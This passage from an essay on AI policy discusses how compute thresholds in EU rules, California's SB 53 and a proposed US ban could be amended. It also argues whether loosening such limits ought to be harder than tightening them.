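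The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. The European Parliament can block the change by a majority of its members, and the Council, which represents national governments, can block it by a qualified majority. Unlike a new law, the change takes effect if neither blocks it. France and Germany could not block a lower threshold by themselves, but they could lobby the Commission not to propose one, and most of the contest would probably take place at that stage.

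California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider technical progress and whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them. The disclosure that several frontier models fall below 10^26 operations gives it an obvious reason to recommend a change. But the legislature can ignore the advice, and companies can lobby against any bill that follows.

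The American bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January 2027. Cappelletti reported in September that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will control both houses in January, and some of them want to make a ban a top priority, but Wilkins thought it unclear whether moderates would support it. Trump could also veto it.

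### Making loosening harder than tightening

None of these amendment procedures explicitly makes it harder to raise a limit than to lower it. A law could do this by letting a regulator lower the limit on its own but requiring a two-thirds vote of the legislature to raise it.

The argument for this depends on how unequal the two kinds of mistake are. Suppose that wrongly raising a limit would do 100 units of harm, while wrongly leaving it in place would cost 10 in lost benefits. If p is the chance that raising the limit is safe, the expected loss from raising it is 100(1 − p), and the expected loss from leaving it is 10p. Raising it is the better choice only if

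p > 100 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.91

so lawmakers should want to be about 91% sure. If both mistakes cost 10, slightly more than 50% would be enough. A higher barrier to loosening therefore makes sense for a ban meant to prevent an irreversible disaster, and much less sense for a law like SB 53, where a mistaken limit mostly leads to unnecessary or missing reports. A developer can also start a delayed training run next year, while nobody can reliably recover every copy of a dangerous model once it has spread.

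However, a two-thirds rule would do little against capability creep. If the regulator is timid or under pressure, it can leave the number alone, and the law will permit more capable AI each year without a vote. To prevent that, the law could lower the limit automatically by a fixed factor every year unless the regulator published evidence that methods had improved more slowly. Inaction would then tighten the limit. Because estimates of progress are so uncertain, the automatic cut would often be wrong, but the regulator would have to explain any correction in public.

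The most serious objection to such rules is that they lock in mistakes. A limit that is ten times too strict could block useful medicine for years because a third of the legislature refuses to change it. Officials may also hesitate to lower a limit if they know that raising it again will be almost impossible. And if companies and voters see no ordinary way to correct a bad limit, they may try to repeal the whole law.

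A ban also makes it difficult to gather the evidence that would justify lifting it. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting a ban, including years of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. But they also expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, which the agreement would forbid anyone to build. Researchers could succeed for a decade with permitted models and still not know whether their methods would work above the line. On MIRI's view of the danger, this is a reason to keep waiting, but to someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated, it looks like a temporary ban with no way to end it.

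Temporary changes could reduce the risk of lock-in. A regulator could cut a limit immediately for a short period and keep the cut only if an independent panel found the evidence adequate. Officials would be more willing to act on early warnings if a mistaken cut expired by itself. Lawmakers could also let the regulator license and closely inspect a single project above the limit, such as a model for designing drugs. That would reduce the pressure to raise the limit for everyone, although companies would have a strong incentive to describe general-purpose models as medical ones.
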